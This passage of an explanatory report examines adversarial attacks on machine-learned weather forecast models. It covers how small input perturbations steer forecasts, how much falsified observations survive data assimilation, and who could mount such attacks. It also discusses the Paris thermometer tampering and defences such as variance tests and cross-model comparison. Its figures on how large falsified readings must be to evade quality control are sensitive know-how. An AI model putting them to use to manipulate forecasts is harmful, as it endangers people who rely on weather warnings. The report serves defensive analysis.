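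They then changed the starting state along the gradient. At each point they multiplied the gradient by the square of the model's forecast change there over the 36 hours, then scaled the result so that the largest changes to the starting state were about 1 °C and 1 metre per second. The kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and fell by up to the same amount when they reversed the sign of the changes. A wind of 20 metres per second would strengthen to about 23 with a rise of 70 and weaken to about 16 with a fall of 70.

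COAMPS, the physics-based model, had shown a similar wind response to changes of comparable size, and a stronger pressure response. When Baño-Medina and colleagues moved the same pattern 20° west, to an area of low sensitivity, SFNO's forecast hardly changed. At least for this storm, then, SFNO was about as sensitive as COAMPS to realistic errors in high-sensitivity areas.

This doesn't rule out extra weaknesses in SFNO. Baño-Medina and colleagues describe the comparison as purely qualitative, because the models used different starting data, variables and grids. Each model also received a perturbation calculated from its own gradient, so the experiment does not show how COAMPS would have responded to SFNO's perturbation. Multiplying by the square of the forecast change concentrates the perturbation where the weather is changing fastest, which probably reduced the influence of any unphysical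 sensitivities in quieter places. An attacker could still exploit any such sensitivities.

### Steering GraphCast towards the real weather

The strongest demonstration of how much a learned model's forecast can be changed comes from work on improving forecasts. In a 2024 study of the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, Vonich and Hakim first tried their method of adjusting GraphCast's starting state so that its forecast better matched the actual weather. They cut the ten-day forecast error by 85%, and the adjusted forecast stayed better than the original for about 22.5 days. The same starting state improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecast by a comparable amount, which suggested that they had mainly corrected errors in ERA5.

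Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, extended the test to the 732 starting times in 2020 that produced the 86% average reduction mentioned earlier. The method reduced the error every time, by at least 77%. These are reductions in squared error, so an 86% reduction means the typical error fell by about 63%. For 61 of the starting times, they optimised over 32 days with more precise arithmetic. The anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height then stayed above the usual threshold of 0.6 for 27.5 days.

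The changes were about as large as ordinary analysis errors. Their standard deviations averaged 0.33 °C for temperature at about 1.5 km, 0.39 m/s for the west–east wind near the jet streams, and 5 m for the height of the 500 hPa surface. The temperature change was about five times the probable limit in the GenCast attack, but the changes steered the weather over the whole globe for two weeks or more.

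The average of all 732 changes makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other research suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding only this average to each starting state reduced the forecast error by 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date. The way these adjustments varied over the globe also faintly matched the mesh on which GraphCast does its calculations, which is unrelated to the atmosphere.

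Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to doubt that their method is in effect an adversarial attack. One, that an attack is meant to increase the error while their method reduces it, is weak because a targeted attack also reduces an error, the distance between the forecast and the false target. A better reason is that the forecast from the adjusted starting state had to match 56 successive states of the atmosphere over 14 days. The starting state contains far fewer values than those 56 states together, so it could not simply encode the answer. GraphCast must therefore be able to produce something very close to the real sequence of weather, although this does not show that the adjusted starting state was closer to the truth.

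They also argue that the atmosphere itself may be predictable for more than 30 days at large scales, and that the missing butterfly effect may therefore not be a fault in learned models. The experiment cannot show this. GraphCast could follow the real weather for a month because it lacks the rapid growth of small-scale errors that would make a more realistic model's forecast diverge.

Learned models let an attacker plan further ahead than physics-based models do. Traditional adjoints assume that a change to the input grows linearly, which usually stops being true after a few days. With a learned model, Vonich and Hakim computed gradients through 32-day forecasts, and each optimisation took about four hours on one graphics processor.

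### Does a change found in one model work in another?

If a change worked equally well in several independent models, it would probably reflect a real sensitivity of the atmosphere. In Vonich and Hakim's work on the 2021 heat wave, changes seemed to carry over well from one model to another, but they did so much less in 732 cases from 2020. At day four, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's squared error by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse.

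About a third of the improvement therefore carried over, but the rest was not necessarily specific to GraphCast. Pangu-Weather reads only one of GraphCast's two input states and has no input for vertical motion. Vonich and Hakim also had to convert the states from a one-degree grid to a much finer one. Each of these mismatches removes part of the adjustment and would also weaken an attack transferred between the two models.

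Hoffman and colleagues ran a similar test with MM5, a physics-based model. They applied temperature changes calculated for Hurricane Andrew on a 20 km grid to a version of the model with a grid of about 7 km and more detailed treatments of rain, clouds and radiation. The changes still weakened the storm, so their effect did not depend on the details of the coarser version. However, the two versions had the same ten vertical layers and shared much of their code, so this was an easier test than transferring the changes between separately developed models.

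Transfer matters even more to researchers who hope to use learned models to influence real weather. Liu, Huang and Lall (2026), in *Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model*, used Aurora to look for places where a small intervention would have a large effect. Their guide was the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small change grows over a period T:

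rate = (1/T) × ln(final size / initial size)

A change that grows fivefold in two days has an exponential growth rate of about 0.8 per day. Liu and colleagues added heat to the lower and middle atmosphere at sensitive places upstream of an extreme event, imitating the heat water vapour releases when cloud seeding makes it condense. In their one case study, less moisture reached the coast at the peak of the event and rain accumulated more slowly.

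Restricting the change to this kind of heating makes it more realistic than altering every variable freely. But the choice of sensitive places and the forecast of the result both came from Aurora. If its sensitivities are wrong there, the same heating could have no effect on the real atmosphere, or a quite different effect.

### The experiment that would decide

The clearest test would apply the same input change to a learned model and a physics-based model. ECMWF is well placed to do this because AIFS and the IFS start from the same analysis. Researchers would choose a forecast quantity, such as the wind over a city in two days' time, and limit the size of the change relative to the usual analysis error in each variable. Within that limit, they would find the change that most affects the chosen quantity in each model, using backpropagation for AIFS and an adjoint for the IFS, then run both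 changes in both models. They would need to repeat this on many dates, in calm and stormy weather, and compare the effects with those of random changes that have the spatial patterns of real analysis errors.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The change calculated for AIFS has a similar effect in both models | AIFS is exploiting a real sensitivity of the atmosphere |
| The change calculated for AIFS has a large effect in AIFS and little in the IFS | The learned model has unphysical sensitivities |
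| The change calculated for the IFS has little effect in AIFS | The learned model misses a sensitivity that the IFS has |
| Each change has a large effect only in the model it was made for | Both models are easy to steer, but through their own peculiarities |

A weak response in the IFS could also have a technical cause. Learned models commonly describe the atmosphere at 13 pressure levels, while the IFS uses more than 100 layers, and converting between them could blur a finely tuned pattern. Researchers could check this by taking the input change that most affects the IFS, converting it to the learned model's levels and back, and measuring how much of its effect remains.

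The closest results so far each cover only part of this design. Chen and colleagues compared learned gradients with exact ones, but only for a simulated layer of fluid. Baño-Medina and colleagues compared a learned model of the atmosphere with a physics-based one, but made a different change in each. Vonich and Hakim ran the same starting states in two models, but both were learned. Leung has announced a comparison between learned and physics-based models but has not yet given figures.

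As future work, Vonich and Hakim suggest running their adjusted starting states in physics-based models. They plan to publish all of these states, so another group could do this test with ordinary forecasts and would not need an adjoint.

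## Could manipulated data reach an operational forecast?

False measurements can reach an operational forecast, but using them to steer it towards a chosen result would be much harder than the experiments with GenCast, GraphCast and FourCastNet suggest. In those experiments, researchers edited the finished analysis. An outside attacker can usually alter only some of the observations that go into it, and data assimilation weighs these against the background forecast and the other observations. Someone apparently tampered with a weather station in Paris in April 2026, and intruders broke into NOAA's computer systems in 2014. Both acts were crude, and there is no known case of a calculated attack on an operational learned model.

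### How much of a false reading survives assimilation

In the earlier example with a single temperature, the analysis moved by K = 0.2 of the difference between the observation and the background. A reading falsified by 2 °C therefore shifted the analysis by 0.4 °C. Other observations of the same temperature dilute the false one further. If there are N thermometers, each with an error of 2 degrees, and the background has an error of 1 degree, the share of each thermometer in the analysis is:

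share = (1/4) / (1 + N/4) = 1/(N + 4)

With one thermometer the share is 0.2, as before. With ten it is 1/14, so the same false reading shifts the analysis by 0.14 °C. With a hundred, the shift is about 0.02 °C.

An attacker can make up for this by falsifying the reading more. The GenCast attack probably limited temperature changes to about 0.07 °C, assuming a background error of 1 °C. To shift the analysis by that much, the attacker would have to change a lone thermometer's reading by 0.35 °C, which is far less than its usual error. With a hundred thermometers, the attacker would have to change one reading by about 7 °C, which quality control would probably reject.

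Repeating the false reading also increases its effect on the analysis, because each background is a forecast from the previous analysis. Suppose a lone thermometer reads 2 °C too high in every cycle, and the short forecast carries the resulting error forward unchanged. The analysis is then 0.4 °C too warm after one cycle, 1.3 °C after five and 1.8 °C after ten. If nine accurate thermometers stood nearby, the error would never exceed 0.2 °C.

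Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit this memory by spreading smaller changes over a longer period. But their attack used a pattern tailored to the weather at one moment, and the most effective pattern changes with the weather. A constant shift is easier to maintain but less useful to an attacker, and forecasting centres routinely estimate and subtract steady biases in satellite instruments.

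Assimilation also restricts the patterns that an attacker can create, because fine, alternating patterns need larger changes to the observations than broad ones do. In its matrix form, K turns a list of changes η to the observations into a change δ = Kη to the analysis. For example, two neighbouring grid points might each have a thermometer with a weight of 0.2 at its own point and 0.1 at the other. An attacker could then warm both points by 0.1 °C by raising both readings by 0.33 °C, but warming one point by 0.1 °C and cooling the other by 0.1 °C would require raising one reading by 1 °C and lowering the other by 1 °C.

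Nobody has measured how much of the published attacks' effect would survive assimilation.

### Would one satellite be enough?

Imgrund and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a satellite in polar orbit. The satellite passes over each place about twice a day, so the attacker could introduce small errors almost everywhere within 12 hours. Nobody can determine exactly how much a single satellite contributes to the analysis, so they base their 0.25% noise limit, which they call conservative, on an average share of 1%.

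Whether the limit is conservative depends on which interpretation of it is correct. If a satellite has 1% of the weight in the analysis and the limit is a temperature change of 0.0025 °C, the attacker has to change the satellite's measurements by the equivalent of 0.25 °C, which would be easy to hide. Under the more likely interpretation, the limit is about 0.07 °C, and the attacker would need a change equivalent to about 7 °C.

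However, the 1% is an average, and one satellite may have a much larger share over a remote ocean that no other satellite has crossed for several hours. If its share were 20%, a change equivalent to 0.35 °C would be enough. An attack would therefore work best where observations are sparse and the forecast is sensitive to them, but the GenCast attack did not restrict its changes to such places.

The 12-hour coverage is also less useful to an attacker if the centre makes analyses more often. DWD makes one every three hours, when a polar-orbiting satellite has seen only about a quarter of the globe. The rest of the false pattern would have to carry over from earlier cycles through the background.

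Most weather satellites measure radiation at several wavelengths, which mainly indicates temperature and humidity. The GenCast attack sets the wind and pressure at each grid point separately, which an attacker who falsifies satellite readings cannot do. This attacker can change the model's input in fewer directions and so will usually need a larger perturbation, as in Fawzi and colleagues' result for classifiers.

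The attacker also has to choose the false readings before the analysis exists. Imgrund and colleagues propose forecasting GenCast's two input states from the two states before them, then calculating the perturbation from that forecast. This could work if the gradient is nearly the same for the forecast states and the real ones. They don't report testing this, and their algorithm starts from the actual states.

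### What the attacker has to know

The published attacks need the model's weights, which are public for many leading models. Imgrund and colleagues note that developers release the weights because nobody has yet raised significant security concerns. ECMWF also regularly publishes its models, so Mahendran and colleagues consider model theft largely irrelevant there.

The weights alone do not tell an attacker which observations to change. If *g* is the gradient of the forecast quantity *q* with respect to the analysis, a change η to the observations has the effect:

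Δq ≈ g·(Kη) = (Kᵀg)·η

Here Kᵀ, the transpose of K, maps the sensitivities from the grid back to the observations. Anyone with the public weights can compute *g*, but K depends on the centre's assimilation software, its error estimates and the other observations used that day. Someone at a forecasting centre might be able to approximate K, while an outsider who had only downloaded GraphCast could not.

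An attacker without the model's weights could work by trial and error, which security researchers call a black-box attack. The attacker would plant a change, see how the forecast responded and adjust the next change. Imgrund and colleagues consider 1,000 attempts the very low end of what such attacks need. With one forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 attempts would take 500 days. On DWD's three-hour schedule, they would still take 125 days.

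The weather changes between attempts, so what the attacker learns from one may not apply to the next. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that a black-box attacker would probably need a universal perturbation, one that works on many different days. Every attempt would also put false data into a monitored system, giving the centre another chance to detect it.

A more practical method is to build a surrogate, a model that behaves like the target, and use it to calculate the attack. The attacker could train it on the centre's published analyses and forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow because the attacker cannot choose the inputs. One forecast every 12 hours gives only 730 examples a year, which is very few for training a global model from scratch.

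An attacker who starts from a related public model needs far fewer examples. The public GraphCast is an obvious surrogate for AIGFS, NOAA's fine-tuned version of it. Nobody has tested how well an attack would carry over from one to the other. Vonich and Hakim's adjustments to the starting state carried over only partly from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather, but those two models differ much more in design than GraphCast and AIGFS do.

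### Keeping up with new forecasts

Forecasting centres replace a false forecast within hours. A centre that runs its model every 12 hours issues three newer forecasts before an event two days away, and one that runs it every three hours issues fifteen. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to keep manipulating the data until someone had acted on the forecast.

Manipulating a forecast becomes harder as the event approaches, because each new perturbation has less time to grow. A perturbation that doubles once a day grows fourfold in two days but only 1.4-fold in 12 hours. One introduced 12 hours before the event would therefore have to be almost three times as large as one introduced two days before to have the same effect. Accurate observations also keep arriving, so an attacker trying to hide a cyclone would have to outweigh more and more direct evidence that it exists.

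Some users, however, act on one forecast at a known hour. A trader who buys electricity for the next day has to decide by a deadline, so a wind forecast that is wrong only in the last run before that deadline could still move the price. An evacuation, by contrast, usually follows several forecasts and a discussion among forecasters. An attacker would therefore usually have to sustain an attack for longer to cause a false hurricane warning than to mislead an energy market with a false wind forecast.

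Later processing of the model's output might not remove the false signal. Imgrund and colleagues point out that statistical corrections work from the same compromised output. These corrections are also designed to remove recurring errors, not a false storm that appears in a single run.

### Who could do it, and why

The difficulty depends strongly on where in the forecasting process the attacker has access.

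| Attacker | Data within reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Someone standing near a weather station | Readings from one site | The background and neighbouring stations outweigh them |
| Someone who breaks into an outside data supplier | Readings from that supplier's instruments | They may form a small part of the total |
| A satellite operator, or a state that controls one | Readings from most of the Earth within 12 hours | The pattern has to survive assimilation |
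| An insider or intruder at a forecasting centre | Possibly the analysis itself | Access controls and monitoring at the centre |

Arif and colleagues identify outside suppliers as a weak point, since some have poorer security than a national weather agency. For satellites, Imgrund and colleagues list sabotage by staff, interference with transmissions, break-ins at ground stations and weaknesses in the satellite's systems as possible routes of attack. They consider the attack beyond the ability of most ordinary cybercriminals but promising for a well-resourced group or a state.

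A state may also not need to break into any system, because a satellite's operator could alter its own data before sharing them with other countries. Mahendran and colleagues call this "not unthinkable" in a time of geopolitical tension and hybrid warfare. A state would still have reasons to hesitate. Its own weather service might use the same data, and other countries could stop using its satellites if they discovered the manipulation.

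An insider who can edit the analysis comes closest to the conditions in the experiments, because the false values do not pass through assimilation. But the insider might also be able to alter the finished forecast directly, without calculating any gradients. The main advantage of changing the analysis is that the manipulation would be harder to detect, because the model would then produce a complete and fairly plausible sequence of maps, whereas a storm drawn into one map might not match the maps before and after it.

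Imgrund and colleagues name three possible aims for an attacker: to cause economic harm with false regional wind forecasts, social disruption with invented extreme weather, or physical harm by hiding a real disaster. Mahendran and colleagues add profit, since forecasts affect agriculture, energy and commodity trading. Climate projections affect insurance costs and property prices, and someone might also want to falsify them to sway public opinion.

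An attacker interested in climate projections might prefer to falsify the training data, which is called data poisoning. Mahendran and colleagues consider this impractical for weather models. ERA5 is a well-documented historical record in which alterations would be easy to detect, and poisoned data would affect only models trained later. The risk is greater for models that developers keep retraining on recent data, as ECMWF did with AIFS in 2026. False observations that got into the operational analyses could then also enter the training data, though a few altered days would have little influence among years of normal ones.

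### Models that read observations directly

Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen and others presented in 2025, is an experimental model that turns observations into a forecast using only learned components, without a separate assimilation step. ECMWF is exploring a similar approach called AI-DOP (direct observation prediction). Mahendran and colleagues describe its network as similar to that of AIFS, but its inputs are measurements instead of a complete grid, including the radiation that satellites record.

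This means an attacker who has the weights no longer needs to know the matrix K. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the forecast with respect to each observation, so the attacker can calculate which readings to change and in which direction. Imgrund and colleagues expect that their attack would then work on the observations themselves. The attacker could also restrict the search to instruments they control, so that those instruments could produce the resulting pattern.

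In the single-temperature example, K always lies between 0 and 1, so a false reading can never shift the analysis by more than its own error. A network learns its own weighting from past data, and ordinary training sets no explicit limit on each observation's influence. The network may learn to discount the kinds of faulty readings that occurred in that data, but a deliberately calculated change need not resemble any of them.

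The attacker still controls only some of the instruments, must act before knowing all the other readings, and must sustain the attack from one forecast to the next. A centre can also apply quality control before the data enter the network. But if it no longer runs a physics-based model, it loses an independent background forecast to check the readings against.

Direct-observation models also make it easier for a defender to trace a forecast back to individual measurements. Mahendran and colleagues explain that the gradients of a model such as AIFS measure the forecast's sensitivity to grid values, which assimilation has already blended from many sources, while those of a direct-observation model measure its sensitivity to each observation. If a surprising storm appeared in the forecast, the centre could see which instruments that prediction depended on most.

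This evidence would need careful handling, because Mahendran and colleagues also warn that small input changes can completely alter such an explanation while hardly affecting the forecast. An attacker might exploit this to direct suspicion at the wrong instrument. Leaving out one satellite's data and rerunning the forecast would be a more reliable check, and it takes little computation with a learned model.

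Neither Imgrund and colleagues nor Mahendran and colleagues tested an attack on a direct-observation model. The design of these models changes the attacker's calculation, but whether they are easier to steer in practice depends on how strongly they respond to individual instruments.

### The temperature spikes in Paris

The clearest recent case of suspected tampering involved a thermometer at Météo-France's station at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport and the betting site Polymarket. On the evening of 6 April 2026, the temperature reading suddenly rose by about 4 °C. On 15 April it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Each spike set that day's highest temperature at the site. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded a similar change.

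The apparent motive was to win bets on Polymarket, an American site where users bet on future events. The site settled its bets on the highest daily temperature in Paris with readings from this station alone. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. An analysis firm cited by Ta Nea found that one trader bet shortly before the second spike and made 180 times the stake. The Straits Times puts the total bet on the two days at roughly $1.4 million, with more than double the usual volume on each day.

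People outside Météo-France helped expose the spikes. Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, noticed on the first evening that the official figure for Paris was 22 °C after an afternoon at around 18 °C. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, also reported the readings. Météo-France's technicians then examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police. Its spokesman declined to answer further questions, so it is unclear whether the agency's automatic checks had caught the spikes earlier.

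Nobody has confirmed how the readings rose. Users of Infoclimat's forum speculated that someone used a battery-powered hair dryer, and Hallali also suspects a heating device near the sensor. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humidity dropped abruptly at about the time of the second spike. This fits a local heat source, because warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. Altering only the temperature in the data stream would have left the humidity unchanged.

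On 19 April 2026, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the weather station at Le Bourget airport, but the bets still depended on one site. The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to Clubic's *Polymarket bloqué en France* (2026). In July, the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026) lists the investigation among the reasons, along with the risk of addiction and the lack of proper identity checks.

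The bets were easy to manipulate because they depended on one sensor's reading alone. In the example with ten thermometers, a false rise of 5 °C in one would shift the analysis by about 0.36 °C at one place. The Paris spikes were also brief, so they may have fallen between the times when forecasting centres take readings. None of the press reports mentions an effect on a forecast. Hallali was more worried about air traffic, because pilots and controllers use the station's readings directly for take-offs and landings.

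A more careful attacker could slightly falsify the readings from several stations. In the same example, raising five of the ten thermometers by 1 °C shifts the analysis as much as raising one by 5 °C. No single reading would look unusual, and comparing neighbouring stations would reveal less because half of them would be wrong too. The attacker would need access to many instruments or to the network that collects their data.

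### The 2014 intrusion at NOAA

Attackers can also get into a weather agency's computer systems, as they did in September 2014. Arif and colleagues, citing a press report from that year, write that the attackers compromised four NOAA websites and temporarily disrupted feeds of satellite images. Arif and colleagues attribute the breach to long-standing weaknesses in the agency's computer security and do not mention any falsified measurements.

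The NOAA incident interrupted the supply of data. A missing feed is obvious, and assimilation can continue with the background forecast and the remaining observations, usually with some loss of accuracy. But a subtly altered feed would be harder to notice. The intrusion makes unauthorised access to a weather agency more plausible, but it does not show that the attackers could have altered the data used in forecasts or worked out which changes would serve their purpose.

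Neither the Paris spikes nor the NOAA intrusion involved an adversarial perturbation. Mahendran and colleagues knew of no such attack outside theoretical settings when ECMWF published their white paper in February 2026. They work for Eviden, a technology company. Two ECMWF employees reviewed the paper, but it does not represent ECMWF's official view.

The lack of known attacks is only moderately reassuring. ECMWF's first learned model had been in operation for just a year when the white paper appeared, and an attacker would try to make a false forecast look like an ordinary error. Learned and physics-based models both miss storms without interference, so one bad forecast would not by itself make a centre suspect its data.

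## What safeguards would forecasting agencies need?

Forecasting agencies would need several safeguards, because each known safeguard misses some kind of attack. Existing quality control should catch crude tampering, and monitoring each data source separately looks more promising than inspecting the finished analysis. Comparing machine-learned forecasts with physics-based ones would expose many false extremes, provided centres do it every day and not only when a forecast looks alarming. Researchers have tested very few of these defences on a weather model, so estimates of how well they would work often rest only on simple calculations.

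### What present quality control catches

Forecasting centres designed quality control to remove faulty readings, not to find deliberate changes. Imgrund and colleagues describe two main kinds of rule. One checks whether a reading fits its neighbours and the readings just before it, and the other checks whether it lies close enough to the best available estimate. For the second kind, a centre might reject an observation *o* when it differs too much from the background *b*:

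|o − b| > k√(σb² + σo²)

The limit is 6.7 °C for a background error of 1 °C, an observation error of 2 °C and k = 3. The 5 °C spike at Paris Charles de Gaulle would pass this check if the background was right, although a rule on changes over time should catch a rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes. Setting k = 2 lowers the limit to 4.5 °C and catches the spike, but it also rejects about 1 good reading in 22 instead of 1 in 370. Many of those good readings would come from places where the background is wrong, such as a storm that is deepening faster than forecast, and the centre needs accurate readings most in those places.

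Imgrund and colleagues argue that quality-control rules cannot detect a perturbation that stays within ordinary noise. This is true of small changes to the analysis, but an attacker who controlled a single satellite would probably have to change its readings by the equivalent of about 7 °C, which quality control might well reject. Imgrund and colleagues did not test their attack against a real centre's quality control, so it is unclear how much of it would get through.

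### Testing the analysis for extra noise

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a more sophisticated statistical check could detect their attack on GenCast. They assumed ideal conditions for the defender, in which the ordinary errors in the analysis are random and have a constant standard deviation σb that the defender knows exactly. An attack of strength ε raises the variance from σb² to σb² + ε². For each attack, they calculated how much noise it needed to produce a false extreme. They then used a chi-square test, which compares a measured variance with the expected one, to calculate how likely the defender was to detect it.

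| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues' method | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| AdvDM | Over 99.99% | 99.92% | Over 99.99% |

The test usually detects the two older methods because they need much more noise. The new method's low detection rates partly reflect a strict alarm threshold. A test for excess variance flags attacked data at least as often as clean data, so a detection rate of 0.20% implies false alarms in at most 0.20% of clean analyses. A centre that accepted false alarms in 5% of clean analyses would detect at least 5% of the attacks. With four analyses a day, it would also have to investigate a false alarm about every five days.

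Sample size sets a more basic limit on how small a change in noise can be detected. A variance estimated from N independent values has a relative uncertainty of √(2/N). This is 0.55% for the 65,160 values of one variable at one height on GenCast's grid, and 0.06% for all 5 million values of an input state. The wind attack increased the noise by about 0.08% on average. On the more likely reading of the study, this raises the variance by 0.16%, which is about 2.5 times the uncertainty for the full input state but less than a third of the uncertainty for a single variable at one height.

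Suppose the defender raises an alarm only when the excess is three times the chance variation. If *r* is the strength of the perturbation as a share of the background error, the attack reaches that threshold when:

r² > 3√(2/N)

The smallest detectable perturbation has 4.4% of the strength of the background error with 5 million values, and 13% with 65,160. Detecting a perturbation half as strong takes 16 times as many values. Real errors are correlated between neighbouring points. If they came in blocks of 1,000, the 5 million values would count as only 5,000 independent ones, and the smallest detectable perturbation would have 24% of the strength of the background error. The background error changes with the weather, and no forecasting centre knows its variance to within 0.16%.

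Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, though they add that other tests might do better. Their experiment rules out a test that looks only at the total amount of noise. An attack also has a tell-tale pattern, because it follows the model's gradient, and the forecasting centre can compute that gradient too. Let *d* be the difference between the new analysis and the background, and *g* the gradient of a forecast quantity that the centre wants to protect. The part of *d* that lies along the gradient is:

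u = g·d/‖g‖

If ordinary differences were independent at every value, with a standard deviation of about σb, *u* would typically be about σb too. An attack aligned with the gradient adds ε√n to *u*, where n is the number of values. With ε at 4% of σb and 5 million values, this is 89σb, which would be easy to detect. If errors were instead identical within blocks of 1,000 values, and the gradient were uniform within each block, ordinary values of *u* would be about 32 times larger, and the attack's contribution would be only about 2.8 times as large as they are. The real margin depends on how much of the natural error lies along the gradient, which nobody has measured for this purpose.

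A simpler version of this check compares each new forecast with the previous one for the same place and hour. If the predicted wind over a city jumps by 30 metres per second between two runs, someone should look at the data. The centre would have to watch many places and quantities, but this takes little computing with a learned model. The check would miss an attack that builds up slowly over many cycles, and it would raise false alarms whenever new observations reveal a real storm. Imgrund and colleagues did not test either version.

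### Looking for weather that does not fit together

The GenCast attack's changes do not have to obey physical relationships between variables, so Imgrund and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies might reveal it. For example, a change in the height of a pressure surface should come with a matching change in the wind. Suppose the attack alters the 500 hPa height by 0.35 m at each point, or 7% of a typical analysis error of 5 m. Neighbouring points about 110 km apart would then typically differ by an extra 0.5 m. At 45° latitude, the balanced wind for that slope is about 0.4 m/s. Real winds routinely depart from balance by more than this, so no single point would look wrong, and a test would have to combine evidence from many points.

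A physical check would work better against larger changes. It would probably detect the cyclone attack on GraphCast, with its unrealistically high pressure surfaces, and the attack on FourCastNet that changed only the temperature near the ground.

An attacker who knows about a consistency check can try to satisfy it. In the FABLE study, Deng and colleagues found that two earlier attacks, TAAOWPF and STPGD, disturbed the natural similarity between neighbouring places and between successive days. A third, ALA, preserved the similarity between days fairly well but not the similarity between places. FABLE disturbs these similarities less, but the setting that kept the input most realistic also followed the attacker's target least closely. A consistency check can therefore be useful even if attackers know about it, because satisfying it reduces their control over the forecast somewhat.

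Attackers might also use learned models to produce realistic changes to input data. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to look for changes that alter a rain forecast and still resemble natural variations of the atmosphere. The study distinguishes these from adversarial perturbations, which exploit faults in a model. The distinction is of little help to a defender, because a false analysis that looks like real weather would pass a physical check.

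In their cyclone study, Deng and colleagues assume a defender who trains an anomaly detector on past observations to estimate how likely a new input is. However, they measure how well their own attack hides by the size of its changes, which does not test it against such a detector.

Imgrund and colleagues point out that extreme weather is anomalous by definition, so an anomaly detector will raise false alarms when forecasts matter most. Attacks are also likely to be rare. If a detector flags 1% of clean analyses and a centre makes four a day, the detector will raise about 146 false alarms in ten years. If one attack occurs in that period, staff who have investigated more than a hundred false alarms could easily dismiss the real one.

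### Watching each data source

A false signal is larger in the attacker's own instruments than in the analysis, so a centre is more likely to find it there. It can record the difference between each instrument's readings and the background, and track the average and variance of those differences over months. Centres already keep such records to correct satellite biases.

In the example with errors of 1 and 2 °C, the differences normally have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. A satellite with a 1% share would need false signals of about 7 °C, which would raise the variance to 54 and be obvious within minutes. Over a remote ocean where the satellite has a 20% share, signals of 0.35 °C would be enough, and they would raise the variance by only 2.5%. About 30,000 independent readings are needed before a rise that small is three times the chance variation. A satellite can deliver that many quickly, but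 the centre would have to know the normal variance to well within 2.5%.

Agencies would need to monitor more than an instrument's mean error. Imgrund and colleagues require the perturbation to average zero for each variable, so it need not shift that mean. A satellite operator could also hide the extra variance by moving the genuine part of the readings closer to the background. The operator would need a good estimate of the background, and the readings would then agree suspiciously well with it. Agencies could check the readings without relying on the background by comparing two satellites that pass over the same place at nearly the same time.

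Mahendran and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring in their white paper for the EU's Destination Earth programme. They suggest checking for outliers and missing values, and comparing stations with their surroundings. They also suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If noise rises by 0.25%, this gap is about 0.0006, roughly the smallest that the test can detect with 5 million independent values. The test would therefore be less sensitive than the variance test when applied to whole analyses. It would be more useful for single instruments, where the false signal is less diluted. Mahendran and colleagues accept that some attacks could bypass monitoring but argue that it still limits what an attacker can do.

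Ground stations also need physical protection. A second thermometer a few metres away, or a camera, would make it much harder to repeat the Paris spikes. Equipping thousands of stations would be expensive, so an agency might start with those whose readings are used to settle bets or insurance contracts, or to make decisions at airports.

### Comparing forecasts from different models

Running a physics-based model alongside the learned one gives the centre a second forecast to compare with the first. ECMWF, NOAA and DWD already run both, so the main extra demand is on forecasters' time when the two forecasts differ.

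Imgrund and colleagues consider an arrangement that uses less computation, in which the centre consults a physics-based model only when the learned model predicts extreme weather. This would miss any attack that conceals a storm. The altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, for example, no longer showed heavy rain over the target region, so it would not have triggered the check. Comparing the two models on every run avoids this problem, because the centre would also investigate when the physics-based model predicts a storm that the learned model does not.

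The comparison works best when an attack changes the forecast by much more than the models normally differ. Let s₁ and s₂ be the typical errors of the two forecasts and ρ the correlation between their errors. Their typical difference is:

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

If two wind forecasts each have a typical error of 2 metres per second and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts usually differ by about 2 metres per second. The GenCast attack shifted the wind by 30.7 metres per second on average at its noise limit. Even if a third of this shift carried over to the physics-based model, the two forecasts would still differ by about 20 metres per second, which would stand out clearly. An attack that moves a cyclone is easier to hide. Deng and colleagues' successful targets for Hurricane Zeta lay 180 and 240 km from the original track on average, and models can disagree by that much over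 nine days without any interference.

The two models also start from the same analysis, so they share any false data in it. If the perturbation exploits a real sensitivity of the atmosphere, both may forecast the same false storm, and their agreement would make forecasters more confident in it. The similar gradients of SFNO and COAMPS for Cyclone Xynthia show that such a shared error is possible. Another centre's forecast is a more independent check because it starts from a separate analysis, but the major centres use many of the same satellites.

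When a learned model and a physics-based model disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. Imgrund and colleagues note that learned models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately, so forecasters who always trusted the physics-based model would lose part of the learned model's benefit. For this reason, they don't consider a hybrid system an adequate countermeasure. Their objection is sound if the comparison has to prove an attack, but a centre can also use the comparison to decide which forecasts' input data to check more closely.

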